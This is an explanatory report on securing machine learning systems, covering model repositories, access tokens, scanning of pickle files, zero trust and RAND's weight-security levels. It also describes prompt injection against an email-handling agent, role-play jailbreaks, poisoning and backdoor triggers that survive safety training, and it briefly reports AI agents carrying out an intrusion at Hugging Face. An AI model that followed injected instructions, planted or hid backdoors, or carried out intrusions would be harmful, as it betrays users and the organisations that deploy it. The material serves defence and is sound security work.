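# Security controls for machine learning systems: model repositories, attack detection, authentication and network segmentation

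## What has to be protected in a machine learning system, and from whom?

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes largely from data and only partly from rules a programmer wrote. Developers feed examples to a training algorithm, which adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. These weights make up the trained model. The system runs on ordinary servers, which need the usual protection against stolen passwords and software bugs. The model also has weaknesses of its own, because an attacker can cause errors with a carefully chosen input or with misleading training examples, without breaking into anything.

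Security engineers divide possible harms into failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when someone reads information without permission, as when a competitor copies a model's weights. Integrity fails when someone changes data or the system's behaviour, and availability fails when legitimate users cannot get the service. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies these categories to AI. It separates predictive AI, which assigns a label or a number to an input, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Predictive systems still dominated industrial use in March 2025.

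A hypothetical online retailer trains a language model on years of customer email. At first the model only sorts refund claims into honest and fraudulent. Later the retailer builds the same model into a program that answers email, looks up orders and pays refunds.

### Training data and weights

The mail archive holds names, addresses and complaints, so theft is the obvious danger, and encryption and access control protect against it as in any database. Tampering is harder to notice. In a poisoning attack, someone inserts or alters training examples to change what the model learns. A fraudster who knows that the retailer retrains on recent mail could send many messages that train the model to flag honest claims as suspicious, until its sorting is useless. Or he could train it to approve any claim that contains a certain odd phrase. Researchers call such a planted response a backdoor, and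 the phrase its trigger. The model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

Poisoning is difficult because the attacker needs some control over the training process, but it has happened. Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted in less than 24 hours in 2016, and campaigns of millions of emails meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Attackers also fed altered ransomware samples to the scanning service VirusTotal so that it would mislabel the whole ransomware family. These systems all kept learning from what the public sent them, so a firm that freezes its training set and reviews additions blocks that route.

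Developers of large models have less control, since they collect much of their data from the web. Dataset publishers often distribute a list of web addresses, and anyone who later acquires one of those sites can change what the next downloader receives. Publishers can address this by supplying a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so that downloaders can reject anything that has changed. A matching hash proves only that the item is unchanged, so an item that was bad from the start would still pass.

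After training, most of the value is in the weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the retailer's servers and study it at leisure for inputs that fool it. An intruder who can write to the file can plant a backdoor directly, and reviewers often cannot audit weights the way they can read the source code of ordinary software. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and even additional safety training. If an attacker only deletes the weights, the retailer can restore them from a backup.

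### The repository, and who may use it

The retailer keeps its weights in a model repository, a service that stores, versions and distributes model files. Hugging Face is a public example, and many organisations run internal ones. Few firms train a large model from scratch, so organisations also use repositories to obtain models that others have trained, and the retailer probably started from one of these.

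Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a user loads the file, so loading a downloaded model can mean running a stranger's program. Scanners can look for such code, but they are much less able to detect a backdoor in the model's weights, because it consists of ordinary numbers. Engineers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Researchers have built language models that appear harmless at full precision and turn harmful after quantisation, so testing the full-precision version does not show that the quantised version is safe.

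Two separate decisions control access to the repository. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request; NIST defines it as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Authorisation determines what that party may do; NIST's glossary describes it as granting or denying access rights to a user, program or process. When an engineer logs in with a password and a hardware key, the repository authenticates her. It then applies authorisation rules that let her download the fraud model but not overwrite it. Authentication fails if a thief logs in with her stolen credentials. Authorisation fails if a careless administrator gives every employee write access, however strong the login.

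Programs usually prove they have access with a token rather than a password. A token is a piece of data, such as the string that a nightly script sends when it fetches the latest weights. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If the script's author publishes the code with the token still in it, anyone who reads the code can fetch the weights too.

The usual way to limit such accidents is least privilege, which means granting a task only the access it needs, for only as long as it needs it. The nightly script should hold a token that lets it read one model and expires by morning. A draft outline from NIST (2026), which adapts the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI, applies the principle to services, models and pipelines as well as users.

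In older corporate networks, a machine inside the office network could reach most other machines inside it, and the defences stood at the edge. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes the weakness of this design, which is that once an attacker has crossed the perimeter, nothing hinders movement from one machine to the next. Under zero trust, the defender assumes that an attacker is already inside, grants no trust based on where a request comes from or who owns the device, and carries out authentication and authorisation as separate steps before any session opens. The retailer's repository therefore applies the same checks to a request from inside the office network as to one from outside.

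John Kindervag coined the name "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester, although the industry's Jericho Forum was already publicising the idea in 2004. Rose and colleagues present zero trust as a set of principles and expect most organisations to run it alongside perimeter defences for a long time. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a later practice guide, grew out of work with 24 collaborators. The most useful detail for AI is the definition of who must pass zero trust checks, which includes applications and other non-human entities as well as people.

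### The serving endpoint

The retailer now puts the model behind a serving endpoint, a network address where other programs send an email and get back a verdict. An attacker at this stage does not need to break in, because the attack is in the content of a valid input. Each request is well formed and may come from a paid-up account, so a firewall has no reason to block it.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Researchers have made a sign classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers who can only query a model and see its answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to create an adversarial example with recent methods. Real attackers seem to use cruder methods. In one study of a commercial phishing page detector, researchers examined 4,600 samples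 that the detector was uncertain about and found 100 adversarial ones, made by cropping, masking and blurring. The face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, including some that used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. This is limited evidence about attackers in general, but it suggests that they try simple methods first.

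The obvious response is to place a detector in front of the model. Two numbers describe its quality:

- true-positive rate = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks
- false-positive rate = harmless inputs flagged ÷ all harmless inputs

Suppose 10,000 claims arrive in a day and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 90 attacks and 99 honest claims. More than half of its alarms are false because honest claims outnumber attacks by 99 to 1. Both rates rise as the retailer makes the detector stricter, so a buyer learns very little from a vendor who quotes only one. Engineers plot one rate against the other as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

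Both numbers also depend on whether the attacker knows about the detector. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. For example, a fraudster who learns that the retailer flags misspelt claims might use a spelling checker. Published defences have a poor record against such attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 defences.

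Confidentiality can also fail at the endpoint, through the model's answers. Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by collecting its answers to many queries. For example, a rival could send sample emails to a classifier, record the verdicts and train its own classifier on them. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, exact extraction is impossible, but a copy that performs similarly may be enough for the rival. Other attacks target the training data. Membership inference, for example, tests whether a particular record was in the training set. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, that answer alone discloses medical information about a person.

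Attackers can reduce a system's availability by flooding it with traffic, as they can with any website, or with energy-latency attacks, which use inputs chosen to require unusually large amounts of computation. Paying users can also threaten the system with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character who has no rules.

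### The agent

The final form of the retailer's system is an agent, software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It opens an email, queries the order database and pays a refund. This combination of input from a stranger and access to the retailer's database and money is new.

In a prompt injection attack, a language model reads text containing hidden instructions and follows them against its user's wishes. For example, a customer's email might contain an instruction for the agent reading it to forward other customers' messages. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the flaw to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. They compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old weakness of websites in which a visitor's text runs as a database command. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by passing the visitor's text separately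 from the command, but language models offered no equally firm separation in 2025.

The damage depends on what the agent can reach. It may leak private mail or pay false refunds, and an injected instruction can also take the service down by setting the model a long pointless task or telling it that it may not use its search tool. Since no mitigation gave full protection, Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that injections will sometimes succeed and to build the surroundings accordingly. Several controls serve that purpose, and most of them predate language models:

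- Workload identity is a cryptographic identity issued to a running program instead of a person. With one, the order database can tell the refund agent from the newsletter program on the same server.
- Delegation passes a limited part of one party's authority to another, with a record of who gave it. A manager might let the agent pay refunds of up to £50 in her name until Friday.
- Segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only listed connections between them, so that the agent can reach the order database and has no path to the repository with the weights.
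- Egress is traffic that leaves a zone or an organisation's network. If the agent's zone may send data only to the payment provider, a hijacked agent has trouble posting customer records to a stranger's website.

None of these makes the model any better at recognising a malicious email. They reduce what a fooled model can do.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST's taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2) covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leaves break-ins at the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity. This division is sensible, though blurry in practice. Patching, backups, logging and access control already address stolen passwords and vulnerable servers, and the retailer should probably put those controls in order first. For the learned part, it cannot expect the assurance that cryptography often gives, where a proof shows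 that a method is secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms. Engineers adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

The taxonomy classifies an attack by the type of system, the stage at which it happens, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. The goals nearly match the three usual headings. The taxonomy uses "privacy" where most security engineers use "confidentiality", because in its field "privacy" covers leaks about the model as well as leaks about people in the training data. For generative systems it adds misuse, which means getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a model's outputs. Misuse fits those headings badly because it may harm people outside the system without leaking a secret or interrupting the service.

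The main classes of attack are evasion (adversarial examples, at deployment), poisoning (during training), privacy attacks and misuse. Prompt injection is not confined to one class, and attackers can use it for any of their goals. NIST also defines prompt injection more broadly than is common, including both indirect injection, where the instructions are in a third party's text, and direct injection, where users themselves try to override the developer's instructions.

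The taxonomy describes the retailer's potential attackers by what they might control. A website owner controls a small part of someone's training data. A supplier may control the weights or the training code, a customer controls the queries, and anyone who can send an email controls text that the agent will read. An employee may control several of these at once. An attacker can also be an AI agent, as in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out.

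The threat also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model fully, in a black-box attack little or nothing beyond its answers, and grey-box attacks lie between. A black-box attacker who steals the weights becomes nearly a white-box one. Keeping the model secret offers limited protection because adversarial examples transfer between models. An input that an attacker crafts against their own model can also fool the retailer's.

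Vassilev and colleagues find that three types of defence against evasion have remained effective. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Randomised smoothing takes the most likely prediction over many noisy copies of an input, which gives a provable guarantee against small enough changes. Both methods usually reduce accuracy. Formal verification proves properties of the network mathematically, but does not yet scale to large models.

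Differential privacy is the strongest tool for protecting training data. It adds calibrated noise so that the result reveals only a bounded amount about any one record. A parameter, ε, sets the bound, and a smaller ε means more privacy but usually a less accurate model. Practitioners often choose large values; the US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release. Differential privacy does not stop someone from copying the model.

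Vassilev and colleagues describe mitigations, and their limits, for each class of attack they cover. Separate controls have long existed for theft, flooding and movement through a network.

| Attack | Control meant to stop it | Where the control gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of stored weights or data | Authentication, least privilege, encryption, egress limits | Insiders and holders of a stolen bearer token pass the checks |
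| Malicious code in a model file | File scanning, proof of origin, loading in isolation | A scan for code does not find a backdoor in the weights |
| Data poisoning | Access control on training data, hashes, filtering of outliers | A few well-disguised samples are hard to find in a large dataset |
| Backdoor in a supplied model | Model inspection, search for triggers, treating the model as untrusted | Most methods assume a fixed trigger pattern |
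| Evasion | Adversarial training, randomised smoothing, formal verification, detectors | Lower accuracy or high cost; adaptive attacks have beaten many detectors |
| Membership inference and data reconstruction | Differential privacy | Lower accuracy; weak guarantees at large ε |
| Model extraction | Query limits, detection of suspicious queries | Well-resourced attackers can get round both |
| Jailbreak | Safety training, filters on inputs and outputs, account monitoring | Filters are open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model |
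| Prompt injection | Marking of untrusted text, detectors, least privilege for the agent | No full protection; limits on access only contain the damage |
| Movement from a hijacked agent to other systems | Workload identity, limited delegation, segmentation | Permitted connections stay open to misuse |
| Flooding and energy-latency attacks | Rate limits, traffic monitoring, caps on computation per request | Heavy legitimate use can look the same |

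## Who may read or change a model in a repository?

Repositories treat reading a model and changing it as separate permissions because the two lead to different harms. If a thief downloads the retailer's fraud model, he still has it even if the retailer cancels his access within the hour. Tampering is easier to reverse because an engineer can restore an older version from the repository. But someone has to notice the tampering first, which is hard if the change is a backdoor.

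Rules for reading a model should keep the number of readers low and make copying hard, while rules for writing should require changes to be checked before anyone uses the result. Only the write rules matter for public models, such as the over 2 million hosted on Hugging Face, because anybody may download them and theft is not a concern.

### Roles, groups and gated models

Only the owner of a private repository on Hugging Face, or the members of the organisation that owns it, can see its files. Each member of an organisation has one of four roles, according to Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations*:

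- Read allows downloads.
- Contributor adds the right to create repositories and to change those, but nobody else's.
- Write allows a member to change, rename or delete any of the organisation's repositories.
- Admin adds control over the members and the organisation's settings.

These roles apply to everything the organisation owns, so a newsletter editor with the read role could download the fraud model. Resource groups limit this access. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* explains that an administrator puts related repositories into a group and gives each person a separate role in it. People outside the group cannot see its private repositories. A member can also hold the organisation role "no_access" and enter only the groups where an administrator has added them. However, one of the two options for auto-join, a setting that adds members to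 a group automatically, includes "no_access" members, so an administrator could give them access by mistake.

Resource groups come only with paid plans. Hugging Face says in a guide to upgrading that in free organisations "everyone has access to everything".

Anyone can find a gated model's page, but each user has to request access to the files. By default, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users get access immediately after sharing some personal information. This gives the author a list of names but keeps hardly anyone out. With manual approval, the author decides on each request. Authors on Hugging Face can approve individual users but not whole organisations, and they can withdraw approval at any time.

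Withdrawing a user's access does not remove copies the user has already made. Meta offered a language model only to approved researchers, but it leaked online in 2023. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

### Tokens

Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three kinds of token. A read token opens every repository that its owner can read. A write token also allows changes wherever the owner can make them. A fine-grained token covers only the repositories and actions that its owner selects. No token can exceed its owner's role in the organisation, but if an administrator pastes a write token into a nightly script, that script can change every repository the administrator can.

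Hugging Face recommends using only fine-grained tokens in production and a separate token for each application, so that cancelling one leaves the others working. According to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, administrators of an organisation on a paid plan can reject all broad read and write tokens, or require their own approval for each fine-grained token that a member creates. On the more expensive Enterprise plan, they can also permanently block a member's token from the organisation's repositories, but the token still works everywhere else.

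When an employee leaves, a script that runs on her personal token either stops or keeps running with the access of someone who no longer works there. Hugging Face introduced service accounts for Enterprise customers in June 2026, according to its *Changelog*. These accounts belong to the organisation and hold only fine-grained tokens.

Personal tokens last until someone revokes them. Since June 2026, Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* has offered an alternative for automated publishing. Many firms build and release software through a pipeline, a series of automated steps on a service such as GitHub Actions. That service gives each job a short-lived signed statement identifying the job. Hugging Face checks the statement and returns a token that works for one repository and expires after an hour. The retailer therefore doesn't need to store a long-lived token that could leak from its code.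 However, an attacker who can edit the pipeline's instructions will also receive a valid token, so the retailer has to guard those instructions as carefully as the repository.

### Reviews, logs and the storage underneath

Models on Hugging Face are Git repositories. Git, the version control tool most programmers use, can hold several parallel versions of the files, called branches. Code hosting services commonly let an administrator protect a branch so that a second person must review any change before it is made. Hugging Face's organisation roles apply to whole repositories, so a member with the write role can change any file directly. Its storage system issues separate read and write tokens for a particular repository and branch, but anyone whose ordinary token already has the matching access can get them.

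A team can still get most of the effect of a protected branch by giving most members read-only access and having them submit changes as pull requests, which someone with write access accepts or declines. Or it can keep released models in a separate repository that very few people can write to.

Audit logs are supposed to reveal misuse after it happens. Each entry in Hugging Face's log records who did what, when and roughly where. *Audit Logs* lists the events recorded, and the company describes the list as complete. It includes new members, role changes, token approvals and deleted repositories, but not downloads of a model or uploads of a new version of a file. Git's history records uploads, but a thief who downloads weights with a valid token would leave no entry in the audit log. The retailer would need to look for signs elsewhere, for example in the overview of token use that administrators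 on paid plans can open.

Internal registries often store a model's files elsewhere. In Google's Vertex AI Model Registry, an upload goes first to a storage bucket, a named container for files in Google's cloud, and the registry keeps only a reference to it. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, one of Google's service accounts loads the files into a serving container when a customer deploys the model. Anyone who can write to the bucket before then can change the model, whatever the registry's permissions are. Because bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, an attacker can also claim a name before its intended owner does and receive files meant for that owner, an attack called bucket squatting. An administrator who reviews access to a registry should therefore review access to its storage at the same time.

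### An example with four parties

Suppose the retailer keeps new versions of its fraud model in a candidate repository and approved versions in a release repository. Four parties need access.

| Party | May read | May write | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five researchers | Candidate and release repositories | Only repositories they created | While they are on the team, with a review every three months |
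| Training job | The starting model and the training data | Candidate repository | Until the run ends, when an administrator revokes its token |
| Deployment pipeline | Candidate repository | Release repository, after two people approve | One hour per run for writing |
| Outside evaluator | No files; it sends queries to a test endpoint | Nothing | Two weeks |

The training job runs many third-party libraries. A malicious one could corrupt a candidate model but could not change the model that customers use. The researchers cannot write to the release repository either. This protects both them and the retailer, because someone who steals a researcher's laptop cannot use it to tamper with a live model. The one-hour token covers a single repository, so the pipeline needs a separate read-only token for the candidates.

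The evaluator's access depends on the test. The evaluator needs only queries to measure how often the model misjudges honest claims, but needs the file to search the weights for a backdoor. For that search, the retailer would issue a fine-grained token that grants read access to one repository. The two-week limit then gives little protection, because after the first download only the contract stops the evaluator from keeping a copy.

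Of the permissions in the table, those of the five researchers create the greatest risk of theft. Each researcher can download the released weights at any time, although much of their work probably only requires running the model.

### Leaked tokens

These arrangements depend on tokens staying secret. In November 2023 researchers at Lasso Security searched Hugging Face and GitHub for text that looked like Hugging Face tokens. They used a Hugging Face function to check whether each token was valid, who owned it and what it permitted, according to TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk*. SecurityWeek reported that they found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and VMware. The tokens of 655 users allowed writing, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's repositories.

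The most serious problem was that exposed Hugging Face API tokens gave write access to models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *Lasso Security investigation uncovers major HuggingFace API token exposure*, this included the repositories of Meta's Llama models and of Bloom and Pythia, two other widely used language models, as well as 14 datasets. A criminal with these tokens could have changed models that many other developers build on.

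Hugging Face had retired an older type of organisation token and blocked it in its software library. Lasso also found that these tokens sometimes still allowed reading, though not writing. The researchers used one with access to Microsoft's account to download private models. Security Boulevard's *Exposed Hugging Face APIs Opened AI Models to Cyberattacks* (2023) reports that Hugging Face fixed the flaw and that many of the companies revoked their tokens.

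Lasso sells security products, and its count covers only what a text search could find on two websites in one month. The count doesn't show how often developers leak tokens or whether criminals had used any of the tokens it found. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for secrets, reports 114 Hugging Face tokens per million commits (saved sets of changes to code) on its undated page *Hugging Face user access token*. That figure may include expired tokens.

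Leaks can also start at the repository's operator. In May 2024 Hugging Face disclosed that it suspected unauthorised access to some secrets users had stored in Spaces, its service for hosting AI apps. It revoked a number of tokens among those secrets. Tokens with write access appeared in public data again in July 2026.

Hugging Face now lets anyone who finds a leaked token report it, even if they have no rights over the account. The company cancels the token everywhere at once and emails the owner. The reply is the same whether or not the token existed, so a thief cannot use the service to test stolen tokens. A stranger who found the token used by the retailer's nightly script could break the script by reporting it, but could do far more harm by using the token.

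### Abandoned account names

An attacker may not need anyone's token if a model's original owner has deleted their account. Programs usually fetch a model by the author's account name followed by the model's name. When an author deletes an account, Hugging Face makes the account name available again, and whoever registers it can publish a model under it. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) examines the consequences.

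If the author deleted the account, programs that load the model get an error, and somebody will probably investigate. The danger is greater if the author first transferred the model to another account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and their developers have no reason to update the name. Once a stranger registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same name, the redirect ends and programs receive the stranger's file.

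Saraf and Balassiano found several Hugging Face models offered on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry whose author accounts no longer existed. For each platform, they registered one of the available account names and uploaded a model containing their own code. Both platforms deployed these models, and the code gave the researchers access to the environment that served them. On Google's platform, this environment was a container with limited access to anything else. The researchers also searched GitHub for code that fetches models by name and reported, without an exact count, thousands of projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

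All the permission checks worked correctly in these tests, because the new owner did own the account and had the right to write to it. Users had treated a name as proof of identity, and the name now belonged to someone else. PyPI, the main repository for Python packages, guards against a similar problem when a project publishes from GitHub. Its *Internals and Technical Details* describes a check of the owner's account number, which a new account with the old name would not share.

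Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks deployment of those models. The underlying risk remained in September 2025. Developers can protect themselves by pinning, which means requesting one exact version by its commit identifier. The identifier is a hash, so a stranger's replacement will not match and the download fails. Developers can also keep a checked copy in their own storage, which protects them if the original vanishes. Neither measure helps if the first version was already malicious. File scanning and signatures are the controls for that case.

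### RAND's security levels

The limits on read access in the table above are probably strict enough for a fraud classifier. For the most capable language models, whose theft could matter to national security, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* proposed five security levels in 2024. RAND drew them up after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. Each level specifies the attackers that a system should withstand and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

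| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access control and an access log, least privilege, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, logging of all sensitive actions, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Fewer people with access, approval by more than one person, interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of security |
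| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

The step from SL2 to SL3 changes the most for ordinary staff. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, no employee can approve her own access to the weights, and those with access use the model through software that prevents them from taking the file. Such an interface would also address the problem of the retailer's five researchers. SL4 adds confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this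 was the right next step, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggests that better interfaces would ease the conflict, which seems right, since the risk comes from the ability to copy the weights. The experts also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave, which some called extremely useful and others ineffective. Opinions differed most on the top two security levels, ranging from the view that security level 3 (SL3) would already stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

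RAND designed the levels as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a certification standard. They cover theft but leave tampering out of scope, so a laboratory could meet SL4 in full and still lack a good rule about who may replace a model.

RAND judged in 2024 that many organisations had already put many of the lower-level measures in place. However, the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some developers still had copies of their weights on researchers' laptops, which falls short of the SL2 benchmark. According to RAND, SL5 was impossible in 2024 because parts of the necessary equipment did not exist. Nevo, the first-named author of the RAND report, calls for a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first version appeared in May 2026, sets out SL5 requirements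 for data centres.

Even perfect control over weights would not stop a rival from learning how a laboratory trains its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to this know-how, which is harder to protect because it is spread over code, documents and people's memories. Someone could reveal some of it in a brief conversation, which repository permissions cannot prevent.

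## How can a downloader check that a model file is safe and genuine?

The retailer's language model probably began as a download from a public repository. Repository permissions control who can upload under an account's name, but they do little to protect a downloader, because the account may belong to a careless or dishonest stranger. So the retailer has to check for itself whether opening the file could run someone else's code and whether the file came from the publisher it expects.

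Engineers can restrict the file format, scan the file, load it with software that blocks unexpected functions, compare its hash with a recorded one and verify a signature. A model with a backdoor in its weights can pass all these checks.

### Pickle and safetensors

A program holds a model in memory as a collection of Python objects while using it. To share the model, a developer turns the objects into a sequence of bytes, and the downloader's software rebuilds them. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and Python carries them out when somebody loads the file.

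Some objects can't be rebuilt from stored values alone. Rebuilding one may require reading a table from disk, for example, so pickle has instructions that fetch a function by name and call it. Pickle allows almost any function, so a malicious file can start a program or send passwords to an attacker. This happens while the file is loading, with all the rights of the person who loaded it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) dates public warnings about the problem back to 2011. Pickle stayed popular because it can store nearly any Python object and because PyTorch, the most widely used machine learning library, relies on it.

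Hugging Face released safetensors, an alternative to pickle, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds a header that describes the blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers. It has no instruction for calling a function, so loading it cannot start a program the way loading a pickle file can. Outside experts have audited the format. A rule that staff may load only safetensors files therefore ensures that the weights file contains data and no code.

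Other formats are harder to judge. GGUF, which many people use to run language models on their own computers, also stores mainly numbers, and Kellas and colleagues knew of no dangerous operations in it. But JFrog (2025), a security company that sells a model scanner, warns that GGUF models can run code when they make predictions.

Many publishers still use pickle. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% contained a pickle model, and 21% contained only pickle models. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it, and developers who adapt a safetensors model sometimes add a pickle file with their training settings, so the retailer's rule has to cover every file in the repository.

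### What safetensors leaves open

A new type of model often needs its own Python code to specify how the software should use the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), including those of well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1. Hugging Face's library runs the code only if the user turns on an option to trust it. The code then has the same rights as any other program the user starts.

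Siddiq and colleagues also ran four common scanners on these repositories. None of the scanners reported anything in the code that would run during loading, because they mainly examine model files. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that the scripts stored with the weights are safe.

Configuration files can also be used in an attack, because some libraries can load code named in a setting. *4M Models Scanned*, by Protect AI, another company that sells model scanning, lists this among the common themes in reports from outside researchers. Protect AI also describes a 2025 flaw in the Keras library that let a model run code despite Keras's security features.

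Safetensors does not protect against backdoors in the weights. According to Verma and Patel in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, these backdoors are nearly invisible to tools that inspect a file without running it.

Malware in a model repository may be outside the weights file, as it was in a case from May 2026. OpenAI had just released Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text. A repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied its description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, reported the repository on 7 May, and Hugging Face disabled it. According to Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026), it had reached first place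 on the site's list of trending models in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads. HiddenLayer thought the count was probably inflated, so it is a poor guide to the number of victims. Popularity is also a poor sign of safety, because an attacker can probably manipulate the download count.

### Scanning

A typical pickle scanner reads the instructions in a file without carrying them out. It lists the functions the file would call and compares them with a denylist, a list of functions known to be dangerous. Hugging Face runs its own tool, picklescan, and added Protect AI's scanner in October 2024 and JFrog's in 2025. Hugging Face shows a warning on a flagged model's page, but in 2024 users could still download the file. Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* reports that a program that fetched a flagged model automatically received no warning.

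Counts of "malicious models" vary greatly because companies count different things. Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. It flags any ability to run code, whatever the author's intention, so its count covers risky files and is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024) gave a much smaller figure, about 100 models. JFrog described these as containing real, harmful payloads, but wrote in the same article that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers and bug hunters to show that an attack was possible. Some only opened the calculator. In Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), JFrog put the number of "truly malicious" models at 10. At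 least one of the suspicious files gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it.

Malicious model files are so rare that most scanner alarms are false. In 2025 JFrog examined all the Hugging Face models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of them harmless. JFrog was advertising a competing scanner at the time, but the figure is plausible. Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan, Protect AI's free scanner, and found a true-positive rate of 89% and a false-positive rate of 6.3%. At these rates, if one pickle file in 1,000 were malicious, nearly 99% of ModelScan's alarms would be false.

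Scanners also miss attacks. In the same test, ModelScan passed 9 of 84 malicious files. Some of these used functions missing from its denylist, and others fetched the harmful part only during loading. A denylist cannot be complete because Python has too many functions and new libraries keep adding more. A research tool that instead loads each file and monitors its behavior missed 40 of the 84, partly because it did not treat reading or writing files as suspicious.

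Attackers have exploited such gaps. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports on two models that the security company ReversingLabs found on the site, both of which gave outsiders control of the victim's computer. According to tianpan.co's blog post *Sign Your Weights*, the attackers had compressed the models in an unusual way that defeated picklescan. The post also lists seven other ways around picklescan that JFrog and another company, Sonatype, disclosed in 2025.

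Many developers use flagged models anyway. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's database. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22.1%, in at least one project. One model that classifies the sentiment of text had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories. If JFrog is right about false alarms, most of these developers came to no harm and so have little reason to heed the next warning.

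### Restricted loading

A restricted loader lets a pickle file use only the functions on an allowlist and stops if the file tries to use any other. Nobody has to predict what an attacker will do, but harmless models also fail to load if they need a function that isn't on the list.

PyTorch's weights-only unpickler has been the default since PyTorch 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that the unpickler would refuse to load. Some libraries turn this protection off so that their models keep working. Flair, a text-processing library, did this, so its users have to rely on scanners.

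PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, creates a separate allowlist for each library. The source code of a library such as flair defines what its models consist of. PickleBall reads this code before anyone loads a model and works through every type of object the model could contain. It then lists the functions and object types that a model file may refer to and, separately, the functions that the file may call. In the tests, the first list usually had 770 to 1,200 entries and the second about 60. A modified version of pickle enforces both lists during loading.

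PickleBall also allows some references to forbidden functions. It replaces each function with an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program later uses the placeholder. This helps because model files often contain material left over from training that isn't needed for predictions.

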